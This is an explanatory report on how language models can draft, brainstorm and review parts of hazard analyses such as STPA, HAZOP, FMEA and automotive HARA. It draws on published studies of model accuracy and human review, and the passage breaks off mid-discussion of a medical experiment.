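# Designing Human-AI Workflows for Hazard Analysis

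## What is hazard analysis, and where can a language model take part?

Hazard analysis is the work of finding out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm. Engineers do it for chemical plants, aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices. They list the hazards, how each could arise and the safeguards against it, ideally while the design is still easy to change. Since about 2023, researchers have tried giving parts of this work to language models. These are programs, such as ChatGPT, that have learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to almost any request. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors already promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent.

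"Hazard" has a narrow meaning here. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as the loss of anything that stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle or a clean river. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state whatever the wind direction. The wind and the nearby town help determine whether anyone dies, but the plant's engineers control neither, so they analyse the release.

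One analyst can do some kinds of analysis, but a team meets to analyze a large plant, often over many sessions. A chair leads the team through the design and a scribe fills in the worksheet. Designers explain how each part should work, and operators describe how people actually use it. An assessor independent of the project examines the result before the system is certified.

### Four methods

According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, the British chemical company ICI devised the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1960s because the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who took part. The team divides the design into parts and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each. In the ministry's example, a ship takes on fuel through a hose from a tanker. There could be "no flow" because someone left the pump's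 inlet valve closed. The pump then runs dry and may break and leak fuel into the sea, and a spark could start a fire. The team records the existing safeguards, in this case the operator's training and a stop button, and recommends an automatic cut-out. HAZOP takes a lot of experts' time and concentrates on single failures.

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. The analyst takes one component at a time and records in a table how it can fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, how serious that would be, how people would notice it and what protects against it. One row in ASEMS's *FMEA/FMECA* covers a blocked sea chest, the intake through which a ship draws seawater into its ballast tanks. The tanks do not fill, and the ship loses stability. The level gauges show the problem, and three other sea chests can take over. FMEA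 works well for mechanical and electrical equipment but poorly for human error and combinations of failures.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced a false sensor signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. An STPA analyst first defines the losses and hazards, then draws a control structure, which is a diagram showing who commands what and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst checks each command for unsafe control actions, which take four forms: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe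 control action could arise.

Carmakers must also rate the hazards they find. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) makes hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA, part of the concept phase of a new system. Analysts place each hazard in a driving situation and grade how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm. Together, these grades determine an integrity level. The strictest level, D, requires the top grade on all three scales. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, through C, B and A, until ordinary quality management is enough.

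Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied all four methods to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. For the HAZOP, they applied seven guide words to 24 functions and identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. They identified five hazards with the HAZOP and six with the STPA. The additional hazard was a moment when neither the driver nor the car is steering. After discussion, the analysts included it in an existing hazard about the handover of control.

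### A water heater, worked by hand

Diemert and Weber (2023) chose a water heater as the example system in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* because they needed one simple enough to describe in everyday words. A controller sends an "enable" signal to a heater, which warms the water in a tank, and a thermometer reports the water temperature back to the controller. Water enters the tank at 5 to 60 degrees C and flows out at the same rate as it flows in. The hazard is water leaving the tank above 90 degrees C.

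Leveson and Thomas require five things of an unsafe control action: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. With one controller, one command and one hazard, the search is short. Two results are:

- The controller provides the enable signal when the water in the tank is already at 90 degrees.
- The controller provides the enable signal for too long when the incoming water is at 60 degrees.

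The warm-inlet case comes from the stated temperature range. If the controller is set to 70 degrees, water that enters at 5 degrees has to be heated by 65 degrees. The same amount of heat would boil water that enters at 60 degrees.

Not providing the signal looks harmless, since the heater stays off and the water came in at 60 degrees or less. An analyst would enter "not applicable" and ought to note why. The entry is correct only if nothing else heats the tank, and Diemert and Weber gave a minimum temperature for the surrounding air but no maximum. They deliberately left out some assumptions to see what ChatGPT would do. The entry also applies only to this hazard. If the hazard were water freezing in the tank, a heater that stays off would be the problem.

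The next step is to identify the causes. According to the description, the thermometer measures the water inside the tank but gives the controller the temperature of the water flowing out. These temperatures can differ because hot water rises. A thermometer near the bottom may read well below the temperature of the water leaving at the top, so the controller keeps heating. Alternatively, the controller may work correctly, but a stuck switch keeps the heater on after the signal stops.

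For this version, Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT six questions, one for each guide phrase. Adding valves and a heat exchanger to the water heater raised the number of questions to 44. Language models are appealing largely because the number of questions grows so much even for a simple system.

### Where a model fits

The four methods share the stages below, though teams go back and forth between stages. Researchers have proposed five roles for a model: drafter, brainstorming partner, checklist reviewer, devil's advocate and scribe. The table places each role where it involves the most work.

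| Stage | In the water heater | Roles for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Parts, signals, assumptions about the inlet water | Drafter, brainstorming partner |
| List hazards | Water leaves above 90 degrees | Drafter, brainstorming partner |
| Find causes | Unsafe enable signals, misleading thermometer | Drafter, brainstorming partner, devil's advocate |
| Rate risk | How badly and how often someone is scalded | Checklist reviewer, devil's advocate |
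| Choose safeguards | A cut-out that works without the controller | Brainstorming partner, devil's advocate |
| Record | Worksheet, reasons, links from cause to hazard | Scribe |
| Review | Second analyst, independent assessor | Checklist reviewer, devil's advocate |

A language model acting as a drafter writes the analysis, and people correct it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it out. The simple water heater would have four slots. This keeps the model from overlooking a combination, but it can still fill a slot badly.

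Diemert and Weber intended the model to be a brainstorming partner. The analyst asks whether some condition could lead to the hazard, reads the reply and decides what to keep. In their trial, 64 percent of replies contained something useful. They do not require the model to be right every time, because a wrong answer, such as one about a tank standing in a hot boiler room, may expose an assumption that nobody wrote down.

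A checklist reviewer looks for errors of form in existing work. Much of the checklist comes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, such as checking that every unsafe control action states its context and traces to a hazard. Ordinary code can do some of this. Tetteh and colleagues run eight automatic checks, including checks for vague wording and missing links, and their tool blocks PDF export until the errors are fixed or an engineer has written a justification.

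A model acting as devil's advocate challenges the substance of a safety claim. If the claim is that the controller always switches off in time, the model might object that the thermometer sits in the coldest part of the tank. Safety engineers call such a specific doubt a defeater, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites practical experience of generating defeaters with AI. A model acting as a scribe formats text, fills in templates and looks up clauses in standards, while people do all the reasoning about safety.

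The same model can fill several of these roles, so a team must also decide when people see its output. Siddique distinguishes four arrangements. In a model-first workflow, people review what the model produced. In an independent parallel workflow, people and the model work separately and a lead analyst merges the results. In a human-first workflow, people finish their own analysis and then ask the model to look for gaps. In the fourth, the model does only clerical work. The order matters because an analyst who has read the model's answer may anchor on it or check less carefully.

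### No answer key

Choosing among these arrangements is difficult because their results are hard to check. Siddique makes a strong case that hazard analysis has no equivalent of software tests. A programmer who doubts a model's code can run tests on it, which don't prove the code correct but do give a quick result that others can repeat.

Hazard analysis is difficult partly because the severity of a hazard depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Becker and colleagues rated the hazard of too little steering as level B if the car's design keeps the driver attentive, and as level D if the driver may have stopped watching the road.

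Nor can anyone prove before operation that a list is complete. Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as

Q = (safety issues found) / (all safety issues that exist),

and nobody knows the denominator. A systematic method helps less than one might hope. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, meaning that no fifth type exists. That guarantees that an analyst who follows the method will consider a signal that lasts too long. It does not guarantee that the analyst will think of inlet water at 60 degrees. Becker and colleagues likewise warn that their 153 malfunctions are not exhaustive and depend on the analyst's judgement.

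Incident records are the nearest thing to an answer key for a hazard analysis, but they arrive late. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two English hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin with three years of reported incidents. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, which neither team had listed. The sample is small and contains only what staff chose to report, so it cannot give a rate of missed hazards. But it shows that experienced professionals can miss a common failure when they analyse their own daily work.

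Competent people also disagree. The two hospital teams, working separately on the same process, did not reach similar conclusions about what could fail or how serious it would be, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that specialists at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, frequency or ease of detection differed by more than five points. The team then met, agreed on scores, dropped two failures and added four. British defence projects usually rate risk on a grid of probability against consequence, according to ASEMS, and this requires the same kind of judgement.

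Hazard analysis has no answer key, so researchers need another way to test a model. They can have experts grade each answer, count the hazards, or compare the model's list with an earlier one by experts. Counting rewards padding. If a team with a model lists 40 hazards and a team without one lists 30, the extra ten may be trivial, and both teams may have missed the most important hazard. Comparing the lists penalises the model for including a real hazard that the experts overlooked.

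Another problem is that most published studies tested models much weaker than those of December 2026. Diemert and Weber, for example, used the ChatGPT of 9 January 2023. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of its 29 governing rules, such as keeping a log of every call to the model, appeared in the output. The tool recovered 26 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15 with a weaker pair. They counted by keyword search, which is crude, but the gap is wide. Older figures for error rates, or for how quickly answers get worse as a system grows, therefore probably understate what current models can do. Better models do not make a hazard list provable or settle disagreements between experts. Findings about how people treat a machine's answer should also last longer than the error rates, although analysts may well check a model less once it is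 usually right.

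## Should the model write the first draft?

The best argument for having the model write the first draft is the amount of routine writing in a hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts the entries for a small system with 5 components and 20 commands. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those can come about in four ways, which makes 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. An analyst who has written 200 scenarios will be tempted to rush the rest. Ordinary code can instead prompt a model once for each entry, so none are skipped out of boredom.

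The same goes for cross-references. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked a model whether each of 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss from Leveson and Thomas's handbook belonged together. The model found every link in the handbook and proposed some that the handbook lacked. At least one of these filled a real gap, because the handbook had not linked the needless irradiation of a bystander to injury to a bystander.

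Speed matters most where the design keeps changing. Carmakers update driving software often, and a change can force them to redo part of the HARA. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes an almost purely model-first workflow, built by a team that included engineers from Volvo Cars. The only input is a description of the function, in this case automatic swerving to avoid a collision. GPT-4 then lists malfunctions, invents 20 road layouts, combines the two into situations where someone could get hurt, rates the severity, writes safety goals and picks out 20 representative events. Nobody intervenes between the steps, and the whole HARA takes less than a day. The team calls the result a "version zero", which engineers then correct or use for brainstorming. At the time of publication, only the team itself had judged its quality.

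Trained safety engineers are also scarce, as Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024) point out in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment*. If a model writes the 300 obvious entries, the few experts can spend their time on the 20 difficult ones. Clegg, McDermid and Habli (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, ask whether "fast but flawed" analysis could be useful for this reason. They note that a model can quickly trace how a shared fault, such as a loss of hydraulic power, spreads through a system.

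A model may even supply what experts forget. In the study by Shebl and colleagues, both hospital teams overlooked omitted doses. These come up often in the literature on hospital medication, so a current model would very probably have listed them.

### Two stops for the engineer

Few researchers want to go as far as Nouri and colleagues. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* argues against asking a model for a finished hazard list in one go. The German research institute has built AS-PHALT, an assistant that requires the engineer to check each stage before the next one begins.

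The engineer starts with a short description of the system. The model uses it to derive requirements, which state what the system should do. For the water heater, one requirement would be that water never leaves the tank above 90 degrees. The engineer corrects the requirements before the analysis continues. A mistake, such as wrongly assuming that the inlet water is cold, is easiest to fix at this stage because every later entry would repeat it.

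The model then generates hazard candidates from the corrected text, guided by hazard categories from safety standards. The candidates follow a fixed format so the engineer can scan them quickly, delete duplicates, flag irrelevant entries and ask for another round. After this review, the tool makes a first assessment of how bad the harm from each remaining hazard would be, how often people are exposed, how probable the event is and whether they could avoid it. It uses these values to calculate a safety integrity level, the machinery equivalent of levels A to D for cars.

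Fraunhofer IKS has also built a Hazard Identification Tool on the same principles. Before the model answers, it searches safety documents and adds useful passages to the question. To improve the search, it first has the model write an imaginary answer and then looks for passages that resemble it. An abstract also titled *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports a small trial in manufacturing. The hazards were of higher quality and better organised than those from an off-the-shelf model, and the experts spent less time than they would have in workshops. But the list was less complete than one that experts had made alone.

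For a hazard analysis, that shortfall matters more than the hours saved. The checkpoints make it easy to fix or remove what the model wrote. Fraunhofer IKS says the engineer should also extend the list, but a neat table of candidates doesn't show which ones are missing.

LASAR, a tool from a sister institute, avoids part of this problem. Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)* describes how it works. The engineer starts with a catalogue of driving situations. The model marks which ones are relevant to the car system, and the engineer checks its choices. For each hazard in each relevant situation, the model proposes the three grades that a HARA needs: severity, exposure and controllability (how avoidable the harm is). It adds an argument, real-world examples and a way to reduce the risk. The engineer accepts or changes the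 proposal, and the tool copies the result into the HARA table.

LASAR takes its situations from a catalogue, so an engineer who reads through the ones the model marked irrelevant can restore any that it wrongly discarded. In AS-PHALT, a hazard that the model fails to generate doesn't appear in the output at all, so an engineer can't find it there. But LASAR relies on the model for the judgement that depends most on experience. Raeisdanaei and colleagues, though enthusiastic about models in general, doubt that a model can reason well enough about matters such as severity. In the case study by Hillen and colleagues, engineers found the model's arguments helpful, and according to Fraunhofer IESE they also grew more confident in the quality of their HARA. This is weak evidence that the model's grades are right, since a fluent argument for a wrong grade would also make engineers more confident.

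### One question, or a conversation?

Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the engineer should intervene by comparing three ways of doing an STPA with ChatGPT (*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2023; published in a journal in 2025). In the one-off scheme, the experts name the system and the method and accept the analysis ChatGPT returns. In the recurring one-way scheme, they ask a question for each step of STPA, five or six in all, but do not examine the answers along the way. In the recurring two-way scheme, they correct each answer using their own knowledge and base the next question on the corrected version.

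Qi and colleagues tried STPA with ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake for cars and on a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to keep the grid from overloading. They checked whether this work identified the same unsafe control actions as the STPAs human experts had already published for each system.

For the brake command, the published analysis lists four unsafe actions: the system does not brake, brakes when no collision threatens, brakes too late, or brakes for too long or too short a time. The one-off scheme missed needless braking and wrong duration. Qi and colleagues report that both recurring schemes found everything on the published lists and more, and that the two-way scheme did best. In the electricity case, ChatGPT suggested that a local and a central controller might send conflicting commands, which the published analysis had not considered. Qi and colleagues conclude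 that experts who work closely with ChatGPT may outperform experts alone. They also rate the two-way scheme high on time, difficulty and required skill, so it saved the least work.

Their own logs make the comparison look weaker. In the two-way braking example, ChatGPT's answer left out brakes that fail to come on at all, surely the most obvious of the four, and the experts added it. ChatGPT did include brakes that stay on after the danger has passed, but the experts' corrected list leaves this out. Qi and colleagues still count this case as found because they match it to an entry about braking force, though they say the experts can add duration when they consolidate the step. In the electricity example, one entry in the experts' corrected list repeats a sentence from the published analysis word for word. The experts apparently knew that analysis, so it is no surprise that their list covers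 it.

A fairer test would have given another team of experts the same time without ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues had no such team, so nobody can tell whether the extra findings came from the model or from a second look.

They also ran two experiments on the wording and content of the questions. In the first, they compared simple, medium and detailed diagrams of the two systems and found no significant difference in the number or share of correct answers. But the simplest diagrams contained only five commands in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In the second, they took 38 commands from the electricity diagrams and asked about each in three ways: plainly, with general advice about role and task, and with a template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action. The template raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over the plain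 question. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than the general advice did, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If that holds up, a strict format makes the draft more accurate but less complete, which is a poor tradeoff when the aim is to miss nothing.

### How much of a draft survives?

Drafts from 2024 needed heavy correction. Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) had ChatGPT-4 do parts of an STPA, and about half of the output was correct, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes an attempt to have ChatGPT identify hazards for a communications satellite. ChatGPT gave entries such as an onboard processor failing to carry out commands, which is a component failure that might cause a hazard, not a dangerous state of the satellite as a whole. After a correction, it produced similar entries and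 stated that the new list followed the STPA guideline. None of its hazards met the handbook's definition. An error at this stage affects the rest of the analysis because every later step builds on the hazards.

By March 2025 the figures looked much better. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. However, 22 of those 49 scenarios concerned hazards of other systems, such as a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, because the prompt had included stray hazards from elsewhere in the handbook. Excluding them leaves 27 of the 50 loss scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the reviewers' verdict on the ground that a loss scenario need not involve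 a particular command. That is true, but a loss scenario for an aircraft's brakes should at least involve the aircraft.

HAZOP drafts have fared worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity, yet only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. A scenario can use the right words and still put the closed valve on the wrong pipe. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, and even if 37 percent were valid, a reviewer would have to discard more than 20. The models also favoured procedural safeguards, which work only if people follow the instructions. A worksheet from Llama cost about one US cent, so almost all the expense of such a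 draft is in the review.

Another complaint is that the model's output is bland. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* surveyed product safety professionals about ChatGPT's FMEA work on six consumer products. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming failures than at giving guidance, which the paper describes as too generic and occasionally outlandish.

*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports the highest figure, 100 percent. The free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, analysed a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press under ISO 12100, the basic standard for machinery risk. Iyenghar compared its ratings with published ones on a scale from a to e. On average, 85 percent of the first answers matched. Experts then sent corrections until the output agreed with the published rating, so the final 100 percent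 follows from the procedure. In ordinary work, experts have no published rating they can use to decide when to stop.

Further questions sometimes made ChatGPT's answers worse. It had correctly rated the risk of the vehicle hitting a worker at level d. When the experts asked it to reassess the risk with extra safeguards in place, it lowered the rating to c, and they had to overrule it. The same happened with one of the three safety functions of the printing press. The prompts had also supplied much of the answer. The first one for the press named the main hazard and all three safety functions. Iyenghar estimates the time saved at roughly 30 to 60 percent. For the vehicle, the work took 35 minutes instead of 90.

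### Newer models on carmakers' records

All of these drafts came from models that are now old. More recently, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on HARA records from real car projects. Its benchmark has 3,000 cases, and the test used 1,000 of them. Every case concerns the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby vary. Certified safety engineers had written up and graded each case.

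The models nearly always identified who was in danger, but they did much worse at describing how the accident would unfold. Wu and colleagues had another model compare the descriptions with the engineers' versions, and the average score was only about 0.2 out of 1. Many descriptions left out something that affects the risk, such as a bend or a slippery surface. The scoring may be a little harsh. In one example, Wu and colleagues fault a model for not saying that the road runs downhill, although the scenario as printed mentions no slope.

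The models were weakest at grading risk. The main measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare integrity levels as much weight as common ones. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.261, and gave the right level in about 42 percent of cases. A short set of fixed rules, one of which gives the top severity grade whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

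Some of the errors make a car safer than it needs to be. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers considered a collision easy to avoid and rated the case level B. The model gave it the worst grade for controllability, two steps above the engineers' grade, which raised the level to D. The dangerous errors are ratings that are too low. The models rated 14.9 percent of the cases that the engineers had placed at levels A to C as needing only ordinary quality management. This rose to 41.0 percent when Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first. That is a problem for LASAR, because its main attraction is that it gives an argument for every grade.

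Disagreement among experts explains little of this gap, since the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90 percent of the time. But SAFARI covers a single malfunction, and the models received only three worked examples before each case, which may not be enough to learn how an industry grades hazards. Newer models may also do better. Until someone shows that they do, a team has good reason to let a model draft hazards and to keep the grading for itself.

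### "An engineer reviews it"

Every workflow described so far ends with a review by an engineer, but a review can mean approving a draft, editing it or searching for what it lacks. Suppose a model has drafted three unsafe control actions for the water heater:

- The controller provides the enable signal when the water in the tank is already at 90 degrees.
- The controller provides the enable signal for too long.
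- The controller does not provide the enable signal, and the water stays cold.

An engineer who only approves reads each line and asks whether it could happen. All three could, so the draft passes within a minute.

An engineer who edits the draft also compares each line with the rules of the method. The line about a signal that lasts "too long" lacks context, so the engineer adds the case of inlet water at 60 degrees. Cold water does not lead to the hazard, so the engineer completes the corrections by changing the cold-water line to "not applicable" and noting why.

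The draft is still incomplete. An engineer who looks for what is missing sets the draft aside, returns to the description of the heater and finds the misleading thermometer. Checking the draft's three lines, however carefully, would not have revealed this problem, because none of them mentions the thermometer.

The survival rates above are almost no help in finding this kind of gap, because they measure only the share of a model's entries that experts accepted. A draft with ten correct entries and ninety missing ones would score 100 percent. An approved entry can also be wrong, as the satellite in the aircraft analysis shows.

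Searching is also slow. An engineer who goes through the whole system again has done much of the analysis by hand, which removes a good part of the promised time saving. The search is probably harder after reading the draft, because three tidy lines make three seem about right. Siddique has tried to calculate what a team loses by letting the model go first. Some safety engineers would add that the insight people gain from doing the analysis matters more than the document.

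A company that wants its reviewers to search therefore has to say so in its procedure and specify what they should search from. For the water heater, the reviewer could list every signal, part and assumption in the description, and next to each one write the entry that covers it. The list would show that the inlet temperature has an entry and the thermometer doesn't.

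## Do people find more hazards with a model as brainstorming partner?

An analyst can write the analysis and ask a model for ideas along the way, instead of correcting a model's draft. Students who worked like this with ChatGPT listed clearly more hazards than students who worked without it. It is less certain that experienced analysts would gain as much, or that the extra entries matter.

Diemert and Weber call this way of working co-hazard analysis. The analyst describes the system at the start of a chat and then asks one question after another. Their description of the water heater first lists its elements. It then explains every arrow in the control structure in short sentences, one of which says that the heater warms the water while the signal is on. Finally, it states the assumptions, such as the range of inlet temperatures, and then the hazard.

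Diemert and Weber wrote "dangerous event" instead of "hazard", in case ChatGPT had learned other definitions of the word. They also included a sentence saying that there were no other dangerous events. When they left it out, ChatGPT suggested others, such as water freezing in the tank. The sentence kept the experiment simple, but a team that wants new ideas would do better without it.

Each question combines a command, one of STPA's guide phrases, such as "too early", and a hazard. For example, the analyst asks whether the controller could push the outgoing water above 90 degrees by giving the enable signal too early. Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 such questions about three versions of the heater. They graded every word of its first reply to each as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

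| Version of the heater | Replies with something useful | Useful words | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 5 of 6 | 49% | 11% |
| With valves | 20 of 28 | 44% | 17% |
| With valves and a heat exchanger | 25 of 44 | 28% | 36% |

The January 2023 version of ChatGPT included something useful in 64 percent of its replies, but only 35 percent of the words were both correct and useful. Much of the rest was padding, such as advice to install safety mechanisms when the question was whether something could go wrong. Diemert and Weber were worried that the results got worse as the test system grew, because even their largest version is far simpler than a real plant.

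### A wrong reason for a "no"

Analysts have to watch for replies like one ChatGPT gave about the largest version, in which valves control the water flowing in and out. Diemert and Weber asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water exceed 90 degrees. ChatGPT answered no, saying that the valve controls only the flow and does not affect the temperature.

They marked the "no" as correct but the reason as wrong. Opening the valve early does affect the temperature. But if the incoming water is never warmer than 60 degrees, as in the simple heater, opening it early cools a hot tank, which is a change in the safe direction.

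An analyst can safely copy the "no" into the worksheet, but one who also believes the reason for it will get later entries wrong. The valve does affect temperature. When it is shut and the heater is on, no cool water comes in, and whatever is left in the tank gets hotter. An analyst who thinks the valve has no effect would conclude that it doesn't matter whether it opens too late or stays shut.

Even the "no" is open to doubt, because cold water that enters at the bottom of the tank, next to the thermometer, can cause the misleading reading that keeps the heater on too long. The "no" assumes that the water mixes well, and it is easy to assume this without writing it down. An analyst who works out why ChatGPT's reason is wrong has to think about where the cold water goes, and may well notice the assumption.

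Diemert and Weber had this experience themselves. Reading ChatGPT's reasons, including the bad ones, often gave them ideas that were not in the reply, so they suspect their figures understate ChatGPT's value. They may be right, but they did not count these ideas, and both knew STPA well. A beginner might have believed that the valve has no effect. The guide phrases alone might also have led them to the same ideas. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who have a model with people who don't.

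### Forty percent more hazards

In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) tested whether ChatGPT helps people spot dangers that a design poses to the workers who will build it. Designers often find this hard because they know little about work on site. The researchers randomly assigned 162 civil and construction engineering students to do the task with or without ChatGPT. The students with ChatGPT identified about 40 percent more hazards.

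*How Reliable Are Large Language Models?* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier controlled experiment by Uddin's group with 42 construction students. The results also favoured language models, and the group recommended using them cautiously in safety teaching.

Uddin and colleagues assigned the students at random, so ChatGPT very probably made the lists longer. But the extra entries may be padding, and a student might have just copied down a list that ChatGPT wrote entirely.

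Uddin and colleagues compared only students with ChatGPT and students without it. A better experiment would add lists written by ChatGPT alone, and would have graders remove false and trivial entries without knowing who wrote them. It would also hide a few known, serious hazards in the design and check who finds them.

Chaudhary and colleagues later tested models alone, though on a different task. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude, 16 photographs of construction work such as welding and crane rigging. A panel of 17 safety experts had found 120 hazards in them. On average the models found 30 percent of these hazards, and only 31 percent of what the models listed was on the experts' list. Claude had the fewest entries that the experts had not listed, but these still made up 58 percent of its list. Some of them may be real hazards the panel overlooked, although 17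 experts probably overlooked few.

According to Chaudhary and colleagues, untrained people do about as well as the models. If that also held for design sessions, Uddin's students must have added something of their own, since copying from a model no better than themselves would not have produced 40 percent more. This inference is uncertain because a model may do much better with a written description than with a photograph, and newer models may do better with both.

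The kinds of hazard the models missed are a greater concern. The models did best on falls, excavations, confined spaces and moving or falling objects, and worst on noise, weather, ergonomics, radiation and pressure. Earlier research had found the same pattern among construction workers. If a model misses the same hazards as the people using it, it can lengthen their list without making the work much safer.

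### What neither side found

In *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment vs Artificial Intelligence*, Lawani, Hare and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the hazards found by people and by a model. In their pilot study, 25 postgraduate students of construction management and ChatGPT assessed the same construction task separately. The students identified 21 types of hazard and ChatGPT identified 20, with 11 in common. ChatGPT found nine types that the students missed, and it missed ten that they found. Merging the lists gives 30 types, 43 percent more than the students had alone. The students also missed 15 of the safeguards ChatGPT proposed, and ChatGPT missed 16 of theirs.

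The overlap also permits a rough estimate of how many hazards both sides missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here the students found 11 of ChatGPT's 20 hazards, or 55 percent. If they also found 55 percent of all the hazards there were, the total is

N = 21 × 20 / 11 ≈ 38,

and the merged list of 30 lacks about eight.

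This calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and that every entry was a real hazard. More than eight hazards are missing from both lists if people and models tend to overlook the same things, as the photographs suggest, but fewer are missing if some entries were not real hazards. The pilot is too small to establish the number. A team can do the same calculation in a minute with its own two lists, and a small overlap between them is a good reason to keep looking.

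### Would experts gain as much?

Uddin and colleagues describe their students as future professionals. Students are easy to recruit and randomise, but a model probably helps them most. Someone who has never worked on a building site benefits from a standard list of site hazards, whereas a safety engineer with 20 years' experience already knows that list, so the gain for experts is likely to be smaller. Experts may still benefit, since both hospital teams overlooked omitted doses.

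Experts may also benefit more from a strange suggestion, because they can tell whether to discard it or follow it up. Diemert and Weber's experience supports this, but they are only two people.

The most useful evidence from professionals is the survey in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams chose six products with a history of recalls, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. In November 2023 they had ChatGPT 3.5 list each product's failure modes, fill in an FMEA table and suggest safeguards. Thirteen professionals then wrote 24 assessments covering five of the products.

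The professionals rated ChatGPT's lists of failure modes more highly than its scores. They called the lists good or better for completeness in 79 percent of the assessments, but rated the likelihood scores only poor or fair in about 70 percent and the severity scores in 54 percent. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams conclude that ChatGPT is better at divergent thinking (producing many possibilities) than at convergent thinking (narrowing them down to a right answer), and suggest that teams may do best to use it only for brainstorming.

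The professionals' comments are more informative than their ratings. One professional was surprised that ChatGPT had mentioned that safety devices can fail. Another noticed that its list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that outside inspectors check it regularly. ChatGPT also proposed building eye protection into a hammer and keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers. A third professional said that its advice about hammers would make as much sense for a steak or an aeroplane.

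However, these people judged a finished list rather than carrying out an analysis with ChatGPT's help, so the ratings do not show whether they would have found more hazards with it. A current model is also unlikely to omit the pressure vessel. But a list can probably still impress most of its readers while lacking something essential.

A medical experiment found a similar split between listing and judging. Weuthen, Otte and colleagues, in *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making* (2025), randomly assigned 56 doctors and medical students to work on cases of occupational lung disease. One group used a GPT-4 Turbo chat window, and the other used its normal tools, such as Google and medical websites. This is a harder test for the model than a comparison with people who have no help.

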